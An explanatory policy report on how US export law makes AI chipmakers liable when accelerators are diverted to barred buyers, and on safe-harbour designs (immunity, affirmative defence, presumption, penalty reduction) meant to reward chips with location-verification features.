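# Export-diversion penalties and safe harbours for chipmakers that adopt verification features

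## How US export law makes a chip firm liable for diversion

The United States restricts exports of advanced computing chips, mainly to keep them out of Chinese military, intelligence and weapons programmes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department regulate both what leaves the country and where it goes afterwards. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), grants licences under them and penalises firms that break them. BIS first controlled the chips used for AI in October 2022 and has rewritten those controls several times since.

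Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a place, buyer or use that its export authorisation does not allow. A chip firm can divert its own product by shipping it to a barred buyer, and a customer or later buyer can divert it long after the firm has sold it. US law holds a firm liable for its own unlawful shipment even if nobody at the firm realised it was unlawful. The firm is usually liable for a customer's later diversion only if it knew, or came close to knowing, about it.

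One proposal would use that liability to encourage chipmakers to build in verification features, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its software that let someone check a fact about the chip after sale, such as its location. The proposal would create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from specified liability if it meets stated conditions. A firm that shipped chips with a working verification feature would escape some or all of the penalties for diversion. The value of that protection depends on how much liability the firm would otherwise face.

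### From the designer to the data centre

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's classification, its destination, the recipient and the intended use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to supply AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company operates elsewhere. Group D:5 is a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.

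BIS tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. The new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It also covers some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

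For example, a Californian firm designs an accelerator, and a foundry in Taiwan fabricates it. A server maker in another country installs it in a server, which a distributor sells to a foreign data centre.

A chip designer makes its first export when it sends a chip's layout file to a foreign foundry. The layout is technology, which BIS counts as an item along with software and physical goods. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control what is sent abroad. Here that is the designer, so it must find out whether the transfer needs a licence.

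US law can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. The EAR's foreign-direct-product rules extend US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Later shipments of these goods between foreign countries are reexports, which can need a licence just as exports do. Whoever controls the shipment is responsible for getting any required licence, and that may be the chip's designer if it owns the chips and directs their delivery.

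A foundry must also establish whether a licence requirement applies when a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors use. BIS treats such an order as a warning sign. As a quick test, BIS says the foundry can multiply the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of the die. If the result is below the threshold, the foundry can be confident that the die's transistor count is too.

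A chip remains under export control when it is built into a server, because BIS also controls servers that contain these chips. Assembly abroad does not necessarily remove that control either. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, took the view that work in South Korea could turn its tools into foreign goods, but BIS rejected that theory, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

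When a server maker abroad sends machines to a third country, it reexports them. A server maker in the United States is the exporter of machines it sells abroad, unless the foreign buyer arranges the shipment through its own American agent. In this "routed export transaction", the buyer's freight forwarder can be the exporter for compliance purposes.

A sale to an American buyer is not an export, and smugglers exploit this. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that straw purchasers took delivery at US warehouses, where workers relabelled the chips before shipping them to China. Morrison Foerster says the goods left under descriptions such as "adapters". In such cases the smuggler is the exporter, and the manufacturer's liability depends mostly on what it knew about the buyer.

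A distributor that ships the servers to a data centre in another country is reexporting them, and it is as strictly liable for a missing licence on that shipment as the manufacturer would be on its own. The firm supplying the distributor may not know who will finally own the goods. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to obtain a signed certification that names the parties and the intended use. It also suggests that customers promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to their own buyers. Most of this is advice, and ignoring it does not in itself break the law, but a seller that does so will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

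A data centre can divert chips without moving them, because the EAR also control transfers within a country, including a change of end user or end use. BIS therefore asks suppliers to get a written attestation that the end user is allowed to operate at the site and that the site has the infrastructure for the servers. It also recommends site visits or independent auditors, and closer scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers. BIS can put a foreign operator on its Entity List even if the operator has violated nothing. Suppliers then need a licence to send specified goods to that operator.

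### Strict liability for a firm's own shipment

Part 764 of the EAR, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, lists the conduct that counts as a violation. The broadest entry forbids any action contrary to ECRA, the EAR or the terms of a licence. It imposes strict liability, meaning that a violation does not require knowledge or intent. A firm that ships an accelerator to China without the necessary licence has committed a violation whether it planned the sale, misclassified the chip or misread the address. Other entries do require knowledge, so the omission here is unlikely to be an oversight.

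The rule can be defended on practical grounds. An exporter normally chooses the goods, the buyer and the route, and it can apply for a licence before shipping. If BIS had to prove knowledge every time, careless firms would do better than careful ones. The firm's state of mind still matters when BIS sets the penalty and when prosecutors consider a criminal case.

Liability for a customer's diversion usually depends on what the seller knew, but not always. If a chip was already bound for China when it left the seller, BIS could treat the sale as an unlicensed export to China with a stop on the way, and strict liability would apply. Knowledge can also determine whether a firm's own export is lawful, because some licence requirements apply only if the exporter knows about a particular use. For example, a chip that could otherwise be exported without a licence may need one if the seller knows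 that a cloud provider will use it to train an AI model for a Chinese military-intelligence end use.

### When a customer's diversion becomes the seller's violation

The main provision on downstream conduct bars anyone who knows that a violation has happened, or is about to, from buying, selling, financing, forwarding, storing or servicing the item concerned. It applies to foreign parties as well as American ones. If a chipmaker sells accelerators in good faith and later learns that they have reached a barred buyer, it does not become guilty of a violation for the original sale, but it would commit one by repairing or upgrading them.

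BIS defines knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include both positive knowledge of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". A sales manager who suspects diversion and decides not to ask may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

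Simple carelessness is harder to fit into the definition. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and dropping the phrase "high probability", which would have moved the test towards what a sensible exporter ought to have realised. The definition in force in 2026 still contains the high-probability test, so BIS needs some evidence of what the firm was aware of or avoided learning.

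Such evidence often consists of red flags, signs in a transaction that the goods may be headed for a barred destination or use. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, if nothing looks abnormal, a seller may rely on what the customer has told it and has no general duty to investigate. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire and then reassess the whole transaction. If it cannot resolve the concern, it should either refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

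Many of the standard red flags are homely. They include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for expensive equipment, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. For AI chips, BIS added a more specific set in May 2025:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or its orders rose sharply after that date.
- Nobody will provide an installation address, or the location of the ultimate parent company is unclear.
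- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space for the servers.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that the users of its service are not headquartered in China.

Some EAR provisions would extend the duty to investigate. Under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025, a seller that knows a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List would have to determine the size of that owner's stake or obtain any licence required. The duty is not currently in force because BIS suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

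The guidance also warns firms against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to let customers discuss the real destination. An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so a firm cannot defend itself by showing that a warning never left a regional sales office. But the ban on self-blinding concerns information that reaches the firm in the normal course of business, and does not plainly oblige a chipmaker to build a new source of information. On that reading, never installing location checks is not self-blinding, but a firm that installs them and then ignores an alert faces serious legal risk. The present rules can therefore make a verification feature a legal burden for the firm that adopts it.

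An alert could also require a firm to correct statements it has made to BIS, such as those in a licence application. These statements remain in effect, and the firm must correct them at once if new information would lead a reasonably prudent person to see that a material fact has changed. There is no equivalent general duty to report a customer's violation. Under the EAR, a person who learns of one *may* notify the agency, and this provision is expressly separate from the reporting requirements that a firm can violate by staying silent.

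Liability for causing or aiding another person's violation is less predictable. The provision covers anyone who causes, aids, induces, permits or approves a prohibited act, and it does not contain the word "knowledge". "Aid and abet" normally implies some awareness of what the other party is doing, but "cause" and "permit" need not, and a manufacturer would worry about how broadly BIS might interpret them. The provision also covers people who ship nothing themselves. In a case about seismic survey equipment, BIS (2020) upheld findings that the foreign firm Nordic Maritime had made an unlawful reexport and that an individual, Innhaug, had caused, aided or abetted it.

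BIS also has some choice about which violation to charge. Unisol sold thermal-imaging cameras for export to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the required licences, after ignoring a warning about their control status. BIS charged it with acting with knowledge of a violation, although GW Thompson Law points out that the agency could have charged an unlicensed export, which does not require proof of knowledge.

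### Fines, prison and the loss of export privileges

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is an inflation-adjusted fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, in the version current in August 2026, gives the 2024 fixed sum of $364,992. Twice the value exceeds that on any transaction above $182,496, so the fixed sum hardly matters for large chip sales unless a firm splits them into many small shipments. A single unlawful $100 million transaction carries a maximum penalty of $200 million, while a thousand unlawful shipments worth $100,000 each carry a combined maximum of about $365 million.

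Criminal liability requires wilfulness. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Justice Department brings these cases, often alongside a civil investigation by BIS. On a large sale, the maximum criminal fine is much smaller than the maximum civil penalty, but the government can also seize property and seek its forfeiture.

For a chip company, a denial of export privileges could be worse than any fine. Under a denial order, BIS can stop a firm from exporting or reexporting anything subject to the EAR and can stop others from supplying it with such items. BIS can also revoke the firm's licences and restrict deals that would benefit it. An accelerator designer that depends on a foreign foundry and foreign customers could lose access to both at once. BIS can narrow an order to particular products, destinations or customers, and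 it can issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation.

BIS often suspends a denial order on condition that the firm pays its penalty and improves its compliance. Applied Materials accepted a three-year suspended order as part of its 2026 settlement. Nordic Maritime received an active 15-year order, and BIS sent a recommended penalty of $31.4 million back to the administrative judge for reconsideration.

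BIS can also require audits and staff training, revoke individual licences, or bar a lawyer or freight forwarder from representing clients before it. Other agencies may add their own measures. The Defense Department, for example, can suspend a violator from government contracts.

### How BIS calculates a penalty

Most civil cases end in a settlement, and BIS publishes guidelines on how its Office of Export Enforcement decides the amount. BIS (2024) issued the current version in a September 2024 rule. The office starts with a base penalty, which depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the firm voluntarily disclosed the violation. It then raises or lowers the figure based on the circumstances, but never above the statutory maximum.

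For one violation involving a $100 million transaction, the ceilings on the base penalty are:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disclosed it voluntarily | Half the transaction value: $50 million | Half the statutory maximum: $100 million |
| BIS learned of it another way | The transaction value: $100 million | The statutory maximum: $200 million |

Voluntary disclosure halves the ceiling on the starting penalty, and a finding that the case is egregious doubles it. A firm that discloses an egregious violation therefore faces the same $100 million ceiling as one that BIS catches in an ordinary violation. BIS can start lower. Applied Materials received a penalty at the top of the range, about $252.5 million on transactions worth about $126 million.

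The table assumes a single charge, but one unlawful shipment can produce several violations, because the exporter may also have filed false statements about the item's classification and licence status. BIS gives the example of a misclassified export that breaks the rules three times. In a settlement before formal charges, BIS generally pursues only the most serious violation in each transaction, but it reserves the right to bring every available charge if talks fail. Three charges arising from the $100 million sale could in theory raise the maximum to $600 million, which gives a firm a strong reason to settle.

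BIS treats a case as egregious when it considers the violation particularly serious. It gives most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the conduct harmed national security or foreign policy. Concealment, a pattern of misconduct and the involvement of senior staff all count against the firm. Deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation is a separate aggravating factor.

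When assessing a firm's awareness, BIS asks whether the firm arranged its business to shield itself from knowledge, or whether a process with a legitimate purpose merely had that effect. A chipmaker that declined to install location checks because of cost or security risks could point to a legitimate reason. Internal emails showing that it wanted to avoid learning where its chips went would make the same decision look like an attempt to shield itself.

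Harm depends partly on how sensitive the item is and how BIS would have treated a licence application. If BIS would probably have approved one, that is a mitigating factor. This may help some sellers more since January 2026, when BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. But case-by-case review does not mean approval is likely, and a buyer on the Entity List would still weaken the argument.

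A firm can also earn mitigation by stopping the conduct quickly, finding its cause, correcting its controls and cooperating beyond the minimum. Cooperation includes past tips that led to enforcement against others, so a chipmaker that had reported customers for diverting chips could gain some credit in a later case of its own. Other factors can count for or against the firm, including its size and experience, its record with BIS, and the value of the unlawful sales relative to its total business.

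The guidelines leave BIS considerable freedom. They create no right to a settlement or particular terms, and they do not limit the penalty the agency may seek in litigation. BIS can close a case with no action or a warning letter. It can also waive a fine and impose training and compliance conditions if a violation was not egregious and caused no serious national security harm.

### Credit for disclosure and compliance

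A voluntary self-disclosure is a firm's own report that it may have violated the rules. It earns credit only if it arrives before BIS or another US agency has learned substantially the same information elsewhere and opened an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorised it. For a significant violation, the firm sends an initial notice as soon as possible and normally has 180 days to supply a full account. BIS recommends that the firm review the previous five years. BIS generally resolves minor or technical violations within 60 days, through a shorter process.

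A firm that reports a possible violation shows that it knows about one, so the ban on dealing in the affected items applies to it. It must ask BIS for permission before it services diverted servers that remain abroad, and permission does not excuse the original violation. The firm only has to notify BIS to bring the items back to the United States.

The halved base penalty applies only to the civil case. BIS may still refer a disclosed violation to the Justice Department. BIS will tell prosecutors that the firm came forward, but they decide how much weight to give the disclosure. A firm that suspects wilful misconduct by its staff therefore cannot assume that reporting it to BIS will protect the firm or the staff from prosecution.

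BIS can give credit for a compliance programme, but not as a fixed percentage. It considers whether the firm had the programme at the time of the violation, whether the programme suited the firm's risks, and whether it caught the problem and prevented further violations. The programme can count against the firm if it uncovered a significant violation that managers chose not to disclose.

The existing rules contain some narrow assurances. For example, BIS treats it as a red flag when a bridge or tunnel connects a chip factory to a building that makes advanced chips. A formal advisory opinion on the factory's technology can resolve that red flag before a supplier ships.

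The penalty guidelines give chipmakers no comparable assurance for verification features. A firm that installed location checks could present them as part of its compliance programme, or as a remedial step after a violation. BIS could then reduce the penalty substantially, slightly or not at all.

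## The case for protecting firms that ship verifiable chips

A chipmaker cannot know in advance how much credit BIS would give it for adding location checks, but it can foresee that they would increase its legal risk. Its liability for a customer's diversion usually depends on what it knew, and the checks would give it more information. The case for a safe harbour is that the government wants firms to look for diversion, so the law should not leave them worse off for doing so.

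### How an alert adds to a firm's liability

Suppose a chipmaker sells 10,000 accelerators through a distributor to a data centre in Malaysia, and someone later moves 500 of them to China. If nothing about the order raised a red flag, the chipmaker faces little risk of a penalty.

Now suppose the chips can answer location checks. In the leading design, a server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. One month, 500 of the chips stop replying, which may have an innocent explanation. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside internet connection.

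Even so, BIS could treat the silence as a red flag, and the chipmaker would then have to investigate before selling to that customer again. If it came to believe diversion was highly probable, it would risk committing a violation itself by repairing or updating the missing chips. Investigators could also demand its records and see who read the alert and when.

The burden grows with the number of chips. If one chip in a thousand produced a false alert each month, a firm monitoring a million chips would have to resolve 1,000 false alerts a month. If it missed a real alert among the false ones, BIS might later call that conscious disregard. A competitor that had never installed the checks would not run this risk, because it would receive no alerts.

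Buyers have a similar worry. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, if a chip turns up away from its approved location, the company holding it could lose its exemption from licensing. The company could also become liable under General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation. An honest data-centre operator might therefore prefer a chip that cannot produce false evidence against it.

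The government badly needs the information. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to mainland China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power (Alvarez & Marsal, *Verifying the Stack*, 2026). BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods (Aarne and Grunewald, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, 2026).

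Location checks could help fill this gap. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the checks would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, despite significant shortcomings. If chipmakers ran the checks, they would see those leads first and bear most of the legal risk of finding them, even though the government would benefit from them.

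Existing incentives only partly solve this problem. Credit for voluntary self-disclosure covers only the firm's own violations, and any credit for reporting a customer is at BIS's discretion. Neither rule prevents an alert that the firm handles responsibly from being used as evidence against it.

Legal risk may not be the main obstacle. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia is already developing location verification without any safe harbour, and reportedly plans to introduce it on its Blackwell chips. But Nvidia describes the software as opt-in, so a customer that intends to divert chips could presumably leave it off. A firm may also find it easier to offer such a service than to accept responsibility for monitoring every chip it sells.

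The other is that a different design could reduce the risk without changing liability. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. If that operator sent unexplained results straight to BIS, the chipmaker would have fewer alerts to answer for. But the chipmaker would also be slower to learn that it should stop supplying a suspicious customer, unless BIS passed the warning on.

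The argument for protection applies only when someone other than the chipmaker diverts the chips. A chipmaker that ships directly to a barred buyer already knows where it sent the goods, so a location check is no added reason to protect it.

### What reformers have proposed for chips

As of early December 2026, no bill or published report appears to propose an explicit safe harbour from diversion liability for chip firms. The idea can be assembled from existing law and from proposals that would reward verification in other ways, mostly by making exports easier.

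The most detailed of these is rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Burga started from a licence exception that let each foreign firm import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year, worth about $42.5 million. In countries with a higher risk of diversion, BIS would cut that limit to 200 for ordinary chips but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

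To obtain the certificate, a chipmaker would have to satisfy BIS that the chip model's security features worked and were costly to defeat. It could do so by hiring independent evaluators or paying outsiders to find flaws. One approval would cover every identical chip. The firm would have to report any evidence of successful tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate. The licence exception came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government has since rescinded, so BIS would need to attach the idea to another export control.

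Burga's proposal also relies on a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a demanding standard. According to the rebuilding.tech proposal, consultants then advised companies to meet the standard, and every major US cloud provider now offers compliant services. This is some evidence that a clear technical condition can change what firms sell. But encryption was already useful to cloud customers for other reasons, whereas a location check mainly benefits the government.

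Aarne and Grunewald propose a licence exception for exports monitored by BIS-accredited private auditors. The auditors would inspect data centres at random and report suspected violations. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. Aarne and Grunewald put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Exporters would not need to apply for a licence, but Aarne and Grunewald do not say that exporters would escape a penalty if an auditor missed a violation.

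An earlier technical paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), suggested that chipmakers might build renewable operating licences into their chips' firmware if doing so let them sell to customers whom the controls would otherwise exclude. CSIS suggests giving firms that volunteer for verification "streamlined" access to US technology, while "reserving punitive measures for persistent noncompliance". This is closer to a promise about penalties, but CSIS does not define persistent noncompliance or propose a legal rule.

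Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy, argues that future export rules should specify how liability is divided between the equipment maker, the integrator, the data-centre operator and the third-party overseer, but it does not say what the division should be. The firm has a disclosed commercial interest because it is a government-approved security consultant on one of the projects it praises.

Congress has considered incentives too. A June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would order the Commerce Department to develop incentives for adopting chip security mechanisms, but would preserve all the department's existing enforcement powers. In November, senators were still considering the Act as one of three chip-security bills for the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip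 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They could add a safe harbour to the defence bill.

Easier access to export markets and protection from penalties would appeal to different firms. A chipmaker gains nothing from a higher export limit in a country where it can already sell freely, and little from immunity if it expects never to be penalised for a customer's diversion. Easier access is simpler for BIS to withdraw than immunity if a feature fails, because the agency can restrict future sales without reopening past ones.

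### Four forms of protection

A safe harbour could offer anything from complete immunity to a modest discount on a fine. No official proposal sets out the conditions, so those in this table are inferred from existing export law and the precedents.

| Form | Who must prove what | How the firm would lose it | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | BIS must prove that an exception to the immunity applies | Lying to get the feature approved, hiding alerts or helping the diversion | Congress |
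| Affirmative defence | BIS proves a violation, then the firm proves that it met the conditions | Knowing of the diversion and failing to act, or concealing results | BIS for civil cases, Congress for criminal ones |
| Rebuttable presumption of due diligence | The firm shows that it ran the checks properly, then BIS must prove that it knew of the diversion or was not diligent | Evidence of actual knowledge, ignored red flags or concealment | BIS for civil cases, Congress for criminal ones |
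| Fixed penalty reduction | BIS proves a violation, then the firm proves that it qualifies for the reduction | A wilful or concealed violation | BIS |

BIS could give chipmakers considerable protection by itself. It decides which transactions need a licence and can authorise conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, and ECRA allows the Commerce Department to set standards for civil penalties by regulation. ECRA also exempts export-control rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally requires public consultation and allows court review. BIS could therefore create a safe harbour quickly, but a later administration could abolish it just as quickly. Chipmakers design products years ahead, so they might not rely on it.

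BIS cannot repeal ECRA's own ban on causing or aiding a violation, or on dealing in goods with knowledge of one. It also cannot stop the Justice Department from prosecuting, but this limit may matter less to an honest firm, because a criminal conviction requires wilfulness and a firm that promptly reports its alerts will rarely look wilful.

### Full immunity and the SAFETY Act

To earn full immunity, a firm would need BIS to approve its verification feature before it shipped any chips. It would then have to keep the feature and the supporting servers working, and report unexplained results by a deadline. In return, the government could not penalise the firm if a customer diverted those chips. BIS would have little opportunity to examine the firm's conduct afterwards, so it would have to be strict when approving the feature. That would be difficult because BIS may lack the time, money and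 expertise to test such features itself, as the rebuilding.tech proposal concedes.

It is harder to decide how long immunity should last once a firm learns of a diversion. Immunity that ended immediately would protect firms mainly when they did not need it, but a firm with unlimited immunity could keep servicing chips it knew were in a Chinese military laboratory. A sensible compromise would protect the firm for a limited period after an alert, provided it reported the alert and followed BIS's instructions. For example, BIS could give every qualifying firm standing permission to keep communicating with suspect chips and updating their firmware for 30 days, so that firms would not have to ask case by case.

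The closest American precedent for immunity is the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 in the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, makers of security equipment feared that one failure could expose them to ruinous lawsuits. The Act lets the department approve anti-terrorism products and services, and gives their sellers two levels of protection.

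A seller whose technology receives a "designation" can be sued only in federal court over an act of terrorism in which the technology was deployed. It owes no punitive damages, and its total liability is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. "Certification" requires a further review of whether the technology works as intended and is safe. It adds a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defence, which defeats many claims over a product's design. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

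The department has approved hundreds of products and services under the Act, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. This shows that companies will submit to a demanding review in exchange for less liability. These approvals are weaker evidence that the Act led companies to create better technology, because many would have sold the same products anyway and firms with good products have the most reason to apply.

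The courts have hardly tested the SAFETY Act's protection. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts argued that the Act barred lawsuits against it because its security contractor held a certification. MGM settled with victims for $800 million before any court had decided the point. The Act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an event was an act of terrorism, and the Secretary had not done so for the shooting.

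The comparison with chips fails in one important respect, because the SAFETY Act limits what private victims can recover, while a chip safe harbour would limit the government's ability to punish conduct that harms national security. The Act also requires insurance, so there is some money to pay victims. Congress could copy the Act's cap rather than its presumption, by limiting what a qualifying firm could pay for a customer's diversion. The firm could then plan for a known maximum loss, but would still lose something if its chips reached a barred buyer.

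### An affirmative defence, as in Ohio

An affirmative defence allows a defendant to avoid liability by proving extra facts, even if the other side has proved its case. A chipmaker would need dated records showing that the chips left with a working verification feature, that the feature could have detected the chips' movement, and that staff investigated and reported each alert. BIS could write this defence into its rules for civil proceedings.

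The defence would help most against charges that do not require knowledge. Suppose BIS proves that chips sold to the Malaysian data centre were already bound for China when they left the seller. The seller could be strictly liable for an unlicensed export, but the defence would excuse it if it had run the checks properly and had no reason to suspect the buyer. The defence could also protect a firm against the broadly worded charge of causing or permitting someone else's violation. It would do much less against a charge of dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation, because a firm without that knowledge would not have committed the violation, and one that knew and did nothing would forfeit the defence.

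Ohio adopted a defence of this kind for data breaches in 2018. A business sued for failing to take reasonable precautions against a breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written cybersecurity programme and complied with it. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Whether the programme is sufficient depends on the size and resources of the business and the sensitivity of its data. The defence applies to tort claims, so a business can still be liable for breaking a contract.

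Ohio's law is voluntary and does not set a minimum standard. A business without a programme does not break the law, but it gets no special defence. When a framework changes, a business that follows it has a year to catch up. A chip rule would need a longer transition for hardware features, because a firm can update the firmware of chips in the field but not their hardware.

Utah passed a similar defence in 2021, with an exception that would suit chips well. A business cannot use the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Applied to diversion, this rule would protect a firm that received an alert only if the firm acted on it.

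There is little direct evidence that these laws made companies more secure. Several states have copied Ohio, which shows that legislators and business groups like the model. But many companies already followed NIST's framework because customers, insurers or other regulations required it, so the effect of the defence is hard to isolate. A business also cannot be sure of the benefit when it decides how much to spend, because it has to prove its compliance in court.

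Ohio could refer to existing frameworks, but chipmakers have no equivalent standard for location checks. CSET recommends that regulators let each firm choose its own method at first, then decide later whether to mandate one. Early adopters would want assurance that their chips would still qualify for the safe harbour after that decision. CSIS proposes that NIST review the technology's feasibility before the government requires anything. That review could also produce the standard that an affirmative defence would need.

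### A presumption of due diligence and the foundry rule

A rebuttable presumption would deal most directly with the problem of alerts. If a firm showed that its verification feature was running and that its staff had followed an agreed procedure for investigating and reporting results, BIS would presume that the firm had exercised due diligence. It would not treat an unresolved alert by itself as proof of knowledge. The agency could overcome the presumption with other evidence, such as an email in which a manager told staff to stop asking about a customer.

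The presumption would not change a firm's strict liability for its own unlawful shipments. The firm would also still have to investigate red flags unrelated to the feature, so it could not ignore a buyer's false address just because its chips were still replying from Malaysia. The weakness is that most of the evidence against the firm would be in its own files, so BIS would have to make access to those files a condition of the presumption.

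BIS already uses a presumption to influence how chip firms behave, although this presumption works against them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it. BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, after chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, had reached the Chinese firm Huawei. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may struggle to tell whether a customer has understated a chip's performance. Huawei and others could exploit this by ordering through an intermediary.

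The rule applies to logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced. BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip that needs a licence, unless someone it trusts attests otherwise. There are three ways for an exporter to overcome the presumption:

- The chip comes from a designer that BIS has approved, or one that has temporary "authorised" status.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests that the finished chip has fewer transistors than the threshold.
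- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and attests to the transistor count.

The threshold is between about 30 and 40 billion transistors, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. BIS gave authorised status to designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries that were not headquartered in China. In return, the foundry had to vet each of those designers using an extra form and report on them to BIS.

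The nearest thing to a safe harbour in the existing chip rules is BIS's advance vetting of certain firms. An exporter that deals with these firms and passes on information can ship with greater legal certainty. But the rule settles what the chip is before it leaves the foundry, and does not excuse anyone if a buyer later diverts it. The rule also relies on trusted companies rather than on a feature in the chip, and CSIS says foundries remain responsible for verifying what designers and packagers tell them.

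The rule changed behaviour quickly. CSIS cites reports that foundries such as TSMC stopped shipping orders packaged at facilities in China, even when BIS had approved the packaging company. This is better evidence than we have for the data-breach laws, but it shows how firms respond to a burden rather than a reward. It also shows that firms may do more than a rule requires when a mistake would be expensive. A presumption in favour of firms with verifiable chips might have a weaker effect, because a firm that ignored it could carry on as before.

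The foundry rule still appears to be in force. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and firms had to comply from 31 January, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS issued it within days of the AI Diffusion Rule but as a separate regulation, so rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule did not remove it. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald described the foundries' quarterly reports to BIS as a current requirement. The original arrangement for authorised designers expired on 13 April 2026, after which designers were to apply for approval. This makes BIS's own vetting more important.

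Alvarez & Marsal also recommends modelling chip rules on rebuttable presumptions in other areas of US trade law, which likewise place the burden on the firm. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, for example, customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Under an equivalent rule for chips, a missing chip would be presumed diverted until its seller or owner accounted for it. Congress could combine the two approaches by presuming against firms that cannot locate their chips and in favour of firms that can.

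### A fixed penalty reduction, as for health data

The most modest form of protection would leave the firm liable but reduce its fine by a set percentage. The firm would have to show that the feature was working before the diversion and that it had reported what it found. With a 25% reduction, a base penalty of $50 million would fall to $37.5 million. BIS could deny the reduction to a firm that acted wilfully or hid alerts. The reduction would not protect anyone from a denial order, a criminal case or the ban on servicing diverted chips.

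BIS could introduce this reduction without Congress, but adding it to the penalty guidelines would not be enough, because they do not bind BIS in litigation. Firms could rely more on a regulation that required the reduction in every qualifying case. The reduction would also be less risky for the government than immunity, because if smugglers learned to defeat the feature, BIS would have given up a quarter of some penalties rather than the full amount.

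Congress took a looser approach to health data in January 2021. It amended the law on electronic health records to make the Department of Health and Human Services consider an organisation's recognised security practices when it investigates a breach of the health-privacy rules. These practices can reduce a fine, end an audit early and favourably, or soften the terms of a settlement. The organisation must show that it had them in place for at least the previous 12 months.

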